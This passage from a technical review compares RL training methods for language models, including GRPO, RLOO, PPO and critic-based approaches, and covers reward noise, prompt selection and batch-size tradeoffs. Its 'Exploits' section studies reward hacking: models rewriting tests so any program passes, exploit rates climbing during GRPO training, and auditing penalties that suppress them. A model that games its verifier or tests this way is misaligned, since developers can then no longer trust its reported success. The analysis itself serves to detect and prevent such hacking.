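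In Le and colleagues' comparison, RL-ZVP beat GRPO by 2.8 points on the 1.7B model and 5.2 points on the 8B model. Jiang and colleagues' method of allocating samples needed fewer responses than RL-ZVP, GRESO or GRPO to reach the target accuracy in their MATH experiment.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the all-right case separately in *Save Your Saturated Data*. They trained Qwen3 models on 4,300 MATH problems that the base model had solved eight times out of eight. In one method, they added two or three rewards of 0 to each all-right group, which gives the real answers an advantage of 0.5 or 0.61 respectively. In another, they asked the policy to write wrong solutions on purpose and put two of them in each group of eight. The table gives the average score on eight tests.

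| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two added zeros | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Three added zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| Deliberately wrong solutions | 31.5 | 41.2 |

The added zeros helped the smaller model a little and hurt the larger one. They reinforce every right answer equally, so they provide no information about what makes an answer right. Deliberately wrong solutions provide a contrast with the right ones, and they helped both models. However, the policy generated them from a different instruction, so the update no longer estimates the policy gradient and may penalize mistakes that the policy would never make on the original prompt.

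Ordinary GRPO also gained 3 points on the larger model, even though that model had seemed to master all its training problems. A policy with a 95% success rate gets eight answers out of eight right about two times in three, so that score doesn't prove that the success rate is 100%.

### Choosing prompts by difficulty

Dynamic sampling uses compute to generate every group it discards. A program that could predict which prompts will produce mixed groups would avoid much of this waste. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) surveys many rules for choosing such prompts, including keeping prompts within a band of success rates and sampling them in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate.

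Choosing which prompts to sample changes the training objective. If RLOO samples prompts in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is a prompt's success rate, a prompt with a 5% success rate is sampled only 19% as often as one with a 50% success rate. Discarding and replacing groups with equal rewards after generation doesn't change the objective, because those groups would have contributed nothing. Skipping a hard prompt before generation also loses the groups with mixed rewards that the prompt would occasionally have produced.

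*Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) samples prompts using a bell curve over estimated success rates, and shifts the curve during training toward the prompts that produce mixed groups. On mathematics, it used 29.6% fewer responses than dynamic sampling. On web research, where tool calls use the most resources, it made 32.7% fewer tool calls than dynamic sampling. Its average score on web research was also higher than with a curve that stayed centered on a 50% success rate.

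All such rules depend on estimates that go out of date as the policy changes. Rules based on a prompt's own history also have no data on a prompt until the policy has responded to it once. This delay can be a serious drawback. Jiang and colleagues found that the first pass through the MATH problems produced around 80% of the total improvement in 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models.

### Giving some prompts more samples

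Jiang and colleagues' method gives extra samples to the prompts whose first few rewards vary most. It measures this spread during the training step itself, so it doesn't rely on a prompt's history. It also worked for programming, where Qwen3-8B needed 1.49 times as many responses with GRPO to reach the same share of fully solved problems. The method is weakest in the first round. If a prompt has a 5% success rate, all four responses earn the same reward 81% of the time, and the method usually drops the prompt for that step.

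Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, instead give hard prompts more samples. They argue that many all-wrong groups result from too few attempts. On one set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right on 26.5% of single attempts but solved 81.3% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. They also say that a model with a 10% success rate has a 19% chance of failing all eight of its attempts. The correct figure is 43%, which strengthens their case.

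The method maximizes the average of $\log p$, where $p$ is a prompt's success rate. The gradient of $\log p$ is $\nabla p/p$. One version produces the factor $1/p$ by allocating samples in proportion to $1/\sqrt p$ and multiplying the advantages by another $1/\sqrt p$. A prompt with a 1% success rate gets five times as many samples as one with 25%, and five times the weight on each. To estimate $p$, the program keeps a running count of past results and starts it above zero, so that it doesn't stop sampling a prompt after a few failures. Another version needs no estimate and samples each prompt until it has enough correct answers.

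With the same total number of responses, the method converged up to twice as fast as GRPO. But a prompt with a 1% success rate needs 100 attempts on average for one right answer, and a problem with a wrong answer key may never get a response that is marked right. The version that estimates $p$ therefore caps the number of responses per prompt.

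## When reward differences do not reflect quality

PPO, RLOO and GRPO make a response more likely if it outscores the alternatives, whatever the reason. A response can score higher because it is better, but also because of a reward model's error, a lucky guess, a trick that fools the verifier, or a rule that scores responses against each other.

### Near-ties

Suppose four responses are equally good and should all score 0.5, but the reward model is slightly off.

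| Score | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.512 | 0.016 | 1.37 |
| 0.503 | 0.004 | 0.34 |
| 0.497 | −0.004 | −0.34 |
| 0.488 | −0.016 | −1.37 |

RLOO gives the responses in this group advantages close to zero, so they have little effect on the update. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation of 0.0087, so reward errors of about 0.01 produce advantages as large as real differences in quality would.

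A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, and its errors often follow features such as length or phrasing. These errors recur from group to group, so the policy can learn them, whereas random errors would cancel over many groups and only add gradient noise. RLOO can also learn recurring errors, but near-tied groups have much less influence on its updates than on GRPO's.

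If true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 for half the prompts in a batch and don't vary for the other half, and every score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the uninformative half supplies about 0.4% of the total squared advantage. Dividing by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, raises that share to 50%.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also models rewards as true quality plus error, and concludes that the division does harm when scores are noisy and close together. In its experiment with a learned reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and variety of responses.

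*Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the problem "illusory advantage" and blames it for reward hacking in image generators. It replaces each image's score with the share of comparisons it wins against the others in its group. Using win rates helps only if the comparisons are more reliable than the scores. Any strict ranking of four images gives win rates of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and therefore GRPO advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, even if the images are equally good.

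With right/wrong rewards, near-ties can't occur. Wei and colleagues note that rewards in a group of up to 16 responses with both right and wrong answers have a standard deviation of at least 0.24, while continuous rewards have no such minimum. They measured the spread of rewards in two simulated control tasks, sampling 16 attempts from each of 512 starting states. The table compares the group at the 95th percentile of spread with the one at the 5th.

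| Task | Ratio of the two standard deviations |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | about 3 or less |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | about 3 or less |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | 22, rising to 657 during training |
| Pendulum, 5 steps | up to 300,000 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives all these groups equal weight. This weighting lowered the final score only in the 25-step Pendulum task. In the 5-step version, even the smallest batches reached almost the best score, so poor weighting did no harm. The policies were small networks and the simulator's rewards were exact, so this experiment shows the effect of overweighting uninformative groups but does not test the effect of learning from a reward model's errors.

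Small bonuses can cause the same problem. As with a KL penalty in the reward, lowering a bonus's coefficient $\lambda$ barely helps when the task rewards are tied. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gave language-model agents a small prediction reward at each step and tried three values of $\lambda$ over a tenfold range. Training collapsed in all three runs, and the advantages reached about 7 to 9 in magnitude, with no trend across $\lambda$. They could grow this large because the program pooled every step of about four attempts, up to 200 samples, before normalizing. With one reward per attempt, a group of four can't produce an advantage above 1.73.

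### Lucky guesses

A verifier that checks only the final answer can't tell reasoning from luck. As *PAPO* (2026) points out, a rigorous derivation and a guess that happens to be right get identical advantages. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, split the success rate into two parts:

$$p=p_r+(1-p_r)\,p_g$$

Here $p_r$ is the probability of reaching the right answer by reasoning, and $p_g$ is the probability of reaching it another way when reasoning fails. With $p_r=10\%$ and random guessing among four options ($p_g=25\%$), the success rate is 32.5%, and 69% of the right answers are guesses.

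They describe three cases in which guesses matter:

- Multiple-choice questions and other tasks have only a few possible answers.
- Many problems in supposedly open-ended training sets have short, common answers. In the MATH training set, 24% of the answers are whole numbers from −10 to 10.
- A search agent can reach the right answer by many routes, including ones with useless searches, and the reward is the same for all of them.

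The second case is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper gives 20.6% as the chance of being right when picking at random from the ten most common MATH answers, but that must be the share of problems with one of those ten answers. A random pick would be right about a tenth as often, or 2% of the time. Still, guesses can matter on problems the policy can't solve. If the answer is a whole number from −10 to 10 and the policy guesses uniformly in that range, a group of 16 contains at least one correct guess 54% of the time. If only one guess is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.87.

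But guessing also produces wrong answers, which training penalizes. Suppose a policy reasons in half its responses and guesses in the other half. The last two columns give the average reward of each approach minus the overall average.

| Question | Reasoning is right | Guessing is right | Reasoning, relative reward | Guessing, relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 40% | 0% | +0.20 | −0.20 |
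| Four options | 40% | 25% | +0.075 | −0.075 |
| Four options, harder | 15% | 25% | −0.05 | +0.05 |

Lucky guesses weaken the signal in favor of reasoning, and they reverse it only if guessing succeeds more often than reasoning. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards doesn't change this, because its average update still points toward a higher success rate. In the last row, guessing earns more reward on average, so even a perfect gradient estimate would teach the policy to guess.

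#### SignBalance

Wang and colleagues' remedy, SignBalance, gives every right answer an advantage of 1. If $k$ of the $G$ answers are right, each wrong one gets $-k/(G-k)$, so the advantages in a mixed group add to zero. With one right answer in 16, the right answer gets 1 and each wrong one gets −0.07, compared with 3.87 and −0.26 under GRPO.

SignBalance still gives a correct guess and a correct reasoned answer in the same group the same advantage. It only changes how much each group counts, using a weight of $k/G$ instead of GRPO's $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Groups with few right answers count for less, including those where luck may explain most of the successes and those where the policy has just begun to solve a hard problem. With large groups, the method performs gradient ascent on $-\log(1-p)$, which emphasizes prompts that the policy has nearly mastered the most.

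The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on MATH with 16 responses per prompt. The table shows their average results on four tests with a limited set of answers and four with open answers.

| Method | Limited answers | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.5% | 30.0% |
| DAPO | 42.8% | 29.7% |
| SignBalance | 43.1% | 30.1% |

SignBalance outperforms GRPO on the tests where the theory predicts it should, but DAPO does almost as well on those tests while still dividing by the standard deviation. Some of the tests are also small. The scores on SAT-Math are all multiples of 1/64, so the 6-point gain there probably amounts to four questions. On MATH-500, an open-answer test, SignBalance scored 3 points below GRPO.

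With a 3-billion-parameter model, SignBalance beat GRPO on all eight tests, by an average of 1 point. Most of those tests have open answers, so the gain may not come mainly from rewarding fewer guesses. A 7-billion-parameter search agent averaged 37.8% on six question-answering tests, compared with 36.0% for Search-R1, a similar agent, but about 70% of that gain came from one test.

### Exploits

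Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task. For example, a model that writes code might change the tests so that any program passes. Suppose $k$ of 16 responses use such an exploit and the rest fail.

| Exploits among 16 | GRPO advantage of each | Weight of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
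| 16 | 0 | 0 |

If only one response in a group of $G$ exploits the verifier, it gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, the largest possible. The group's total push toward exploiting is strongest when half the responses do it, so an exploit should spread slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as nearly all responses use it. Once every response uses it, the group produces no gradient. Repairing the verifier at that point doesn't help by itself, because all the responses then fail and their rewards are still equal.

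Honest attempts sometimes succeed, which slows the spread. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a model that can either bluff, for a reward of $b$, or attempt a real refutation, which earns $r$ with probability $p$. If $h$ is the share of honest attempts and the program subtracts the group mean without dividing, the average push toward bluffing is proportional to

$$h(1-h)(b-pr)$$

Bluffing becomes more common only if it earns more reward than an honest attempt does on average. If a coding exploit and a correct program both earn a reward of 1, training reinforces the exploit strongly on problems the model usually fails and hardly at all on problems it nearly always solves.

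#### Exploit rates during training

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models an arithmetic puzzle as a program and a test file. A model could solve the puzzle, or it could change the numbers or the test. GRPO training rewarded any program that passed the test, and the researchers separately checked whether the model had solved the puzzle.

Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained an exploit. Exploit rates started near zero, rose within 100 steps of GRPO, and peaked at 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. This fits how GRPO works, since it can amplify an exploit only after the policy has sampled it. If 1.2% of a policy's solutions contained an exploit, about three of the 32 groups of eight solutions in each batch would include one.

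They also varied the share of cheating examples among 2,000. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, though it reached that rate sooner with a higher share. Two Qwen models leveled off at 19% and 40% with a 5% share, and at about 45–52% with the larger shares. The arithmetic alone doesn't predict these plateaus or explain why Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even after fine-tuning on the contaminated solutions.

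*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows an exploit becoming almost universal over 20 rounds of GRPO. The share of responses that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs followed the same pattern. At the start, 39% of responses were exploits and 30.5% were rejected. If the rejected responses were honest attempts, the verifier accepted only half of the honest attempts but all of the exploits. In that case, the formula predicts that exploits will displace correct answers, even though both earn the same reward.

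#### Penalizing exploits

A more reliable check, such as a full set of tests, often takes too many resources to run on every response. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues studied how to use a limited number of these checks. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which a response could define its own test function. The starting model cheated in 24% of its responses. Each training step used 16 groups of 16 responses. Passing earned a reward of 3.5, and an ordinary failure that compiled earned 0.5.

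Under this arithmetic, the effect of catching an exploit should depend on the reward it then gets. Suppose a group has four exploits and twelve ordinary failures. If the exploits go uncaught, they are rewarded as passes, and each has an advantage of 1.73. If the developers catch all four and give them 0.5, the same reward as a failure, all the rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training. If they instead give them −2.5, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it, each exploit's advantage becomes −1.73.

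The table gives exploit rates over the last 10 of 40 training steps. Each row with checks comes from a single run.

| Groups checked per step | Reward for a caught exploit | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% |
| 8 at random | 0.5 | 42.5% |
| 8 with the fewest passes | 0.5 | 46.4% |
| 8 with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% |

When the researchers checked every passing response but scored exploits as ordinary failures, exploit rates were still 1% to 21% in three runs. The heavier penalty removed the exploits.

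Which groups developers check also matters. An exploit gets its largest advantage when few other responses pass, so Li and colleagues checked the groups with the fewest passes first. With the heavier penalty and checks on a third of the passing responses, checking in this order nearly eliminated exploits within about ten steps in all three runs. Checking groups in random order left exploit rates of 36–52%. The size of the advantages may not be the only reason for the difference. Early in training, 55–63% of the checks on low-pass groups found an exploit, compared with 44–46% of the random checks.

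In 33 of 39 runs, the sign of the summed advantages that exploits would receive at the start of training correctly predicted whether the exploit would die out. The size of the sum was a less useful predictor, since one checking rule made it more negative than the low-pass rule did, yet left more exploits. Even the heavier penalty has no effect when it falls on all 16 responses in a group.

### Rewards that depend on the group

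Under the diversity bonuses mentioned earlier, a response affects the others' rewards and therefore its own baseline. Gao and colleagues work out what this does to the update. Let $\mathrm{own}(y)$ be the reward that response $y$ can expect, and $\mathrm{ext}(y)$ the total that the other $G-1$ responses can expect when $y$ is in their group. If the goal is a high average reward for the group, the true gradient is

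$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathrm{own}(y)+\mathrm{ext}(y))\,s\big]$$

where $s$ is the score vector of $y$. Subtracting the others' average reward gives, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\mathrm{own}(y)-\frac{\mathrm{ext}(y)}{G-1}\Big)s\Big]$$

With ordinary rewards, $\mathrm{ext}(y)$ is the same for every response and drops out. With a diversity bonus, $\mathrm{ext}(y)$ has the wrong sign, so the update penalizes a response for raising the others' rewards. Gao and colleagues compare this to a tournament among the responses.

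When each response earns a bonus for its average distance to the others, a distinctive response raises its own reward and the others' total by the same amount. The bonus should therefore count twice, but GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation counts it only $(G-2)/(G-1)$ times. That is none of its proper weight at $G=2$, a third at $G=4$, three sevenths at $G=8$, and always less than half. Developers can correct a simple distance bonus at $G=4$ by tripling its coefficient, but no coefficient works at $G=2$. The reward in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* multiplies quality by distance, and no coefficient fully corrects it at any group size.

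Some group-dependent rewards still work with GRPO. The win rates in *Pref-GRPO* always have the same average, so the true gradient of the group's average reward is zero, but GRPO's update still favors images that win more comparisons, as the developers intend. But if every response receives the score of the best one in its group, all the rewards are equal and give GRPO no learning signal.

#### Team-GRPO

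The correction, Team-GRPO, credits a response with what it adds to the group. Let $R(\mathcal G)$ be the total reward of the group and $R(\mathcal G\setminus y_i)$ the total after removing $y_i$ and recomputing the other rewards without it. The advantage is

$$A_i=R(\mathcal G)-\frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\mathcal G\setminus y_i)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $y_i$, so it is a valid baseline and the average update follows the true gradient. The formula reduces to RLOO's for ordinary rewards, and it needs no extra calls to a reward model for bonuses based on pairwise distances.

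Suppose three of four responses give answer A and one gives answer B. Each response gets a reward of 1 for quality, plus the share of the other three responses that give a different answer.

| Answer | Reward | Total without one such response | RLOO advantage | Team-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (three responses) | 1.33 | 5 | −0.22 | −0.67 |
| B (one response) | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |

The total reward is 6. Team-GRPO's advantages are three times RLOO's, which restores the bonus's full weight. If there are only two responses, removing one leaves no other response to compare with the remaining one, so Team-GRPO estimates the baseline from the remaining response and the rest of the batch.

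In the opinion-matching experiment described earlier, ordinary GRPO still performed poorly with larger groups. With four or eight samples per question, GRPO without division by the standard deviation ended with a squared error of 0.18, barely better than the untrained model, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 for Team-GRPO. Adding the division made GRPO slightly worse at four samples.

Gao and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on open-ended requests, with a reward that multiplied quality by a diversity bonus. They then drew ten responses to each of 400 test prompts. Utility is the total quality of the responses that say something new, with less weight given to later ones.

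| Training | Distinct answers in ten | Utility | Quality of the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, $G=2$ | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, $G=2$ | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, $G=8$ | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, $G=8$ | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime below 50, the model trained with GRPO on pairs answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. Doubling the weight of the diversity bonus from 1 to 2 reduced the number of distinct answers under GRPO from 3.19 to 2.65. For two responses with qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$ at distance $d$, and a bonus of weight $\lambda$, the first response's advantage is $\tfrac12(q_1-q_2)(1+\lambda d)$. A larger weight therefore only strengthens the preference for the better response, and this effect grows with the distance between the two.

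Team-GRPO makes responses more varied, but each one is somewhat lower in quality. A developer whose users see only one answer might prefer the GRPO model, although training with a reward for quality alone would be simpler.

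## Critic or group: which estimator works better when

PPO and GRPO estimate the same gradient, but PPO's advantages can contain the critic's errors. GRPO has no critic, but it gives every token in a response the same advantage, which usually makes its estimates noisier. A larger batch reduces noise but doesn't remove the critic's errors, so the better choice depends partly on how many responses go into each update.

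### Alignment and noise

Wei and colleagues at Scale AI express this tradeoff in a formula. They compare only the directions of gradients, because optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a gradient's overall length. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $\hat g$ the estimate from one response and $V$ the variance of that estimate. The formula uses two quantities:

$$c=\cos\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\,g\big),\qquad \nu=\frac{V}{\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2}$$

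The alignment $c$ is 1 if the estimator points in the right direction on average. The noise scale $\nu$ compares the variance with the squared length of the average estimate. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

The batch estimate's component along the true gradient averages $c\,\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|$, and its squared length averages $\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2(1+\nu/B)$. Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives the formula, which is accurate when the length varies little between batches.

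Quadrupling the batch roughly doubles the cosine when $B$ is far below $\nu$, but the cosine levels off at $c$ when $B$ is far above $\nu$. Subtracting the group mean gives $c=1$ at the first update on a batch, because the factor $(G-1)/G$ changes only the length of the expected gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation can lower $c$, since it changes the relative weights of prompts. PPO's $c$ falls below 1 when $\lambda$ is below 1 and the critic is inaccurate.

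The table applies the formula to three invented estimators. Bootstrapping means relying on the critic's later predictions instead of the actual reward, and "heavy" and "light" describe how much PPO does this.

| Responses per update | PPO, heavy ($c=0.8$, $\nu=280$) | PPO, light ($c=0.98$, $\nu=500$) | Group mean ($c=1$, $\nu=1{,}000$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
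| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 8,000 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Let $c$ and $\nu_P$ be PPO's alignment and noise scale, and $\nu_G$ the noise scale of a group estimator with an alignment of 1. Setting their expected cosines equal gives the batch size at which they cross:

$$B^*=\frac{c^2\nu_G-\nu_P}{1-c^2}$$

The group estimator overtakes heavily bootstrapped PPO at 1,000 responses and lightly bootstrapped PPO at about 11,600. Its lead over lightly bootstrapped PPO never exceeds 0.02, so an experiment would probably show a tie between those two.

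### What a critic adds when rewards are tied

GRPO loses less to zero-spread groups than it seems to, which weakens the case for a critic. At a 5% success rate, about two thirds of groups of eight have no spread. But a critic that knew the success rate exactly, and nothing about the individual responses, would give each wrong answer an advantage of only −0.05. At any success rate $p$, the average squared advantage is $p(1-p)$ with this critic and $p(1-p)\,G/(G-1)$ with RLOO's baseline. If the errors in the score vectors are independent, RLOO therefore needs only 14% more responses than this critic at $G=8$, and 7% more at $G=16$.

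A critic can help much more by updating its prediction as a response unfolds. Suppose a 1,000-token solution has a 50% chance of success until a fatal mistake at token 200. An accurate critic predicts 0.5 up to that token and 0 afterward. At $\lambda=1$, PPO gives the first 200 tokens an advantage of −0.5 and the other 800 an advantage of zero. Subtracting a group mean of 0.5 instead gives all 1,000 tokens an advantage of −0.5. The last 800 tokens had no effect on the outcome, so they add only noise. If all tokens have score vectors of similar length, this response contributes five times as much variance as it would with the critic.

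A critic can provide a signal even when every response in the group is wrong. Suppose a good step raises the chance of success from 5% to 50%, and a later mistake lowers it to zero. The temporal-difference errors are 0.45 and −0.5, so with a small $\lambda$ PPO reinforces the good step and penalizes the mistake. GRPO has no signal if the other responses in the group also fail. But the critic must have learned these predictions from successes on this prompt or similar ones. If the policy never solves the prompt, an accurate critic predicts zero throughout, and PPO has no signal either.

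### When GRPO catches up

Wei and colleagues tested the tradeoff in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same rule for turning advantages into updates and the same number of responses per update, but PPO sampled one response per prompt, while GRPO sampled up to 16.

The control tasks were Pendulum and HalfCheetah, with episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions and five runs per setting. For mathematics, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens and three runs per setting. They also trained Qwen3.5-4B as an agent that types commands into a terminal, with up to 64 turns, a context of 65,536 tokens and only one run per setting. Hidden tests determined the agent's reward.

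PPO adapted $\lambda$ to the length of each response using VAPO's formula, in which a smaller $\alpha$ means heavier bootstrapping. The table gives the result at the largest batch tested, then the batch size at which GRPO began to lead or PPO stopped leading. A lead is a difference of more than two standard errors.

| Task | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
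| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads, 4 | GRPO leads, 4 | GRPO leads, 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 | GRPO leads, 256 | GRPO leads, 1,024 | GRPO leads, 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 | GRPO leads, 65,536 | tie, 65,536 | tie, 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | GRPO leads, 16 | GRPO leads, 16 | GRPO leads, 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | GRPO leads, 4,096 | tie, 16,384 | PPO leads |
| HalfCheetah, 200 | tie, 256 | PPO leads | PPO leads |
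| Mathematics | GRPO leads, 1,024 | tie, 1,024 | tie, 256 |
| Terminal agent | not tested | tie, 2,048 | tie, 2,048 |

GRPO usually needed larger batches to catch up when episodes were longer. The squared lengths of the token score vectors add up as a response grows, while a right/wrong reward stays between 0 and 1, so the variance of the gradient estimate can grow in proportion to the response's length. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's measured noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. Lower variance may also help explain why RLOO did so well on the short responses in Ahmadian and colleagues' 2024 comparison.

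The gradient measurements support the formula, at least for small networks. Wei and colleagues estimated $c$ and $\nu$ from batches of 65,536 episodes and used them to predict the cosine at smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. PPO's alignment in HalfCheetah was always lower than GRPO's, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. The researchers did not test the formula on language models, whose training departs from its assumptions in several ways.

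For the language models, the average test scores in percent were:

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
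| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal agent | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agent | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal agent | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the choice of method never changed the score by more than 2.7 points, while raising GRPO's batch from 4 to 1,024 responses added 8 points. The exact batch size at which the methods tie is uncertain. At 256 responses, the two lightly bootstrapped versions of PPO differ by 0.1 point, but one counts as ahead of GRPO and the other as tied because the tied version varied more between runs.

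The terminal results are even less certain, because their standard errors come from repeated tests of one trained model and so leave out the variation between training runs. A gap of 4 to 6 points at two batch sizes is still fairly good evidence that the critic helped, but the tie at 2,048 could easily have been different in a second run.

PPO's critics also had information that the policy lacked: reference solutions in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks. This made little difference in mathematics. At the last token, a critic with the reference solutions explained 97% of the variance in rewards and one without them explained only 53%, but the trained policies' average test scores differed by at most 0.3 points. The two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of a response. Wei and colleagues did not report this comparison for terminal agents,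 where the grading tests might help the critic more. Both policies were also small by 2026 standards.

### Is the critic worth its compute?

A critic adds training work to every update, but it can reduce the number of responses needed. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512. Wei and colleagues estimate that PPO used 91 H100 GPU-hours and GRPO used 342. The PPO figure leaves out about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the terminal PPO runs shared. A developer who trained only one policy would need about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total.

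At 2,048 responses per update, GRPO matched PPO's score with 18–29% less compute. Part of the reduction comes from groups whose responses all get the same reward, since a program can skip the training computation for them. In mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 responses per update reached the highest average score of any setting and used less compute than any run with 4,096.

Generation accounted for about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in the terminal tasks. The estimates exclude the processors that run the agents' commands, whose use grows with the number of responses. Both facts favor a critic when each attempt at a task takes a lot of computation. But within each setting, every method made the same number of updates, so the experiments don't show whether small-batch GRPO would catch up if it trained for longer.

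### The return of critics

Several critic-based methods have beaten GRPO since 2025, usually after their developers changed how they trained the critic. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B and scored 60% on AIME 2024, compared with published results of 50% for DAPO and 47% for DeepSeek's GRPO model. Their ordinary PPO run scored 5%. They then removed VAPO's seven changes to PPO one at a time:

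| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60% |
| Without pretraining the critic | 11% |
| Same $\lambda$ for critic and policy | 33% |
| Without adapting $\lambda$ to length | 45% |
| Without asymmetric clipping | 46% |
| Without equal weight for every token | 53% |
| Without extra imitation of right answers | 54% |
| One response per prompt instead of 16 | 55% |

The largest drops came from changes to the critic and $\lambda$, which suggests that poor critic training was the main reason ordinary PPO failed. VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO reflects more than its critic, because VAPO also imitates right answers, which added about 6 points. VAPO used $\alpha=0.05$, so it bootstrapped even more heavily than the PPO version that did worst at large batch sizes in Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs. The best amount of bootstrapping evidently depends on more than batch size.

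#### One response at a time

Groups cause another problem when generation and training run at the same time. GRPO can't compute advantages until the slowest response in the group is finished, and by then the policy may have changed several times since it generated the others. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAO, which avoids this wait by sampling one response per prompt. SAO uses a pretrained critic, which it updates twice for each policy update, and excludes from training any token whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated it.

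They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 128 responses per update. The mathematics tests allowed the model to run Python code.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% | 76.0% | 55.8% |
| GRPO, ignoring outdated tokens | 93.5% | 70.8% | 84.0% | 70.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 88.3% | 74.0% |

Most of SAO's lead over ordinary GRPO comes from ignoring outdated tokens. When GRPO ignores them too, SAO's lead shrinks to about 4 points. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, SAO scored 29.8% and this improved GRPO scored 27.0%. These results fit the finding that critics help most with small batches. When Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with the average of each prompt's last eight rewards, the AIME score fell to 79.8%, so one response per prompt works well only with a good baseline. They report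 that developers used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, repeated the method on Qwen3-4B without pretraining the critic. On mathematics without tools, GRPO scored 11.1 points higher than the critic-based method after 200 steps and 1.7 higher after 500. With a Python tool, the critic-based method scored 6.0 points lower than GRPO after 100 steps but 1.4 higher after 500. The final gaps are small enough to be chance, but the early ones show that an untrained critic hurts early performance. When policy training began, the variance of the critic's errors was about four times the variance of its targets on mathematics and six times with the tool, so always predicting the average target would have been more accurate.

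An untrained critic doesn't fully explain the gap on mathematics, though, because the method fell behind only after about step 50, when the critic was already better than a constant guess. Bai and colleagues' remedy is to start with group-based advantages and switch to the critic once its predictions are good enough.

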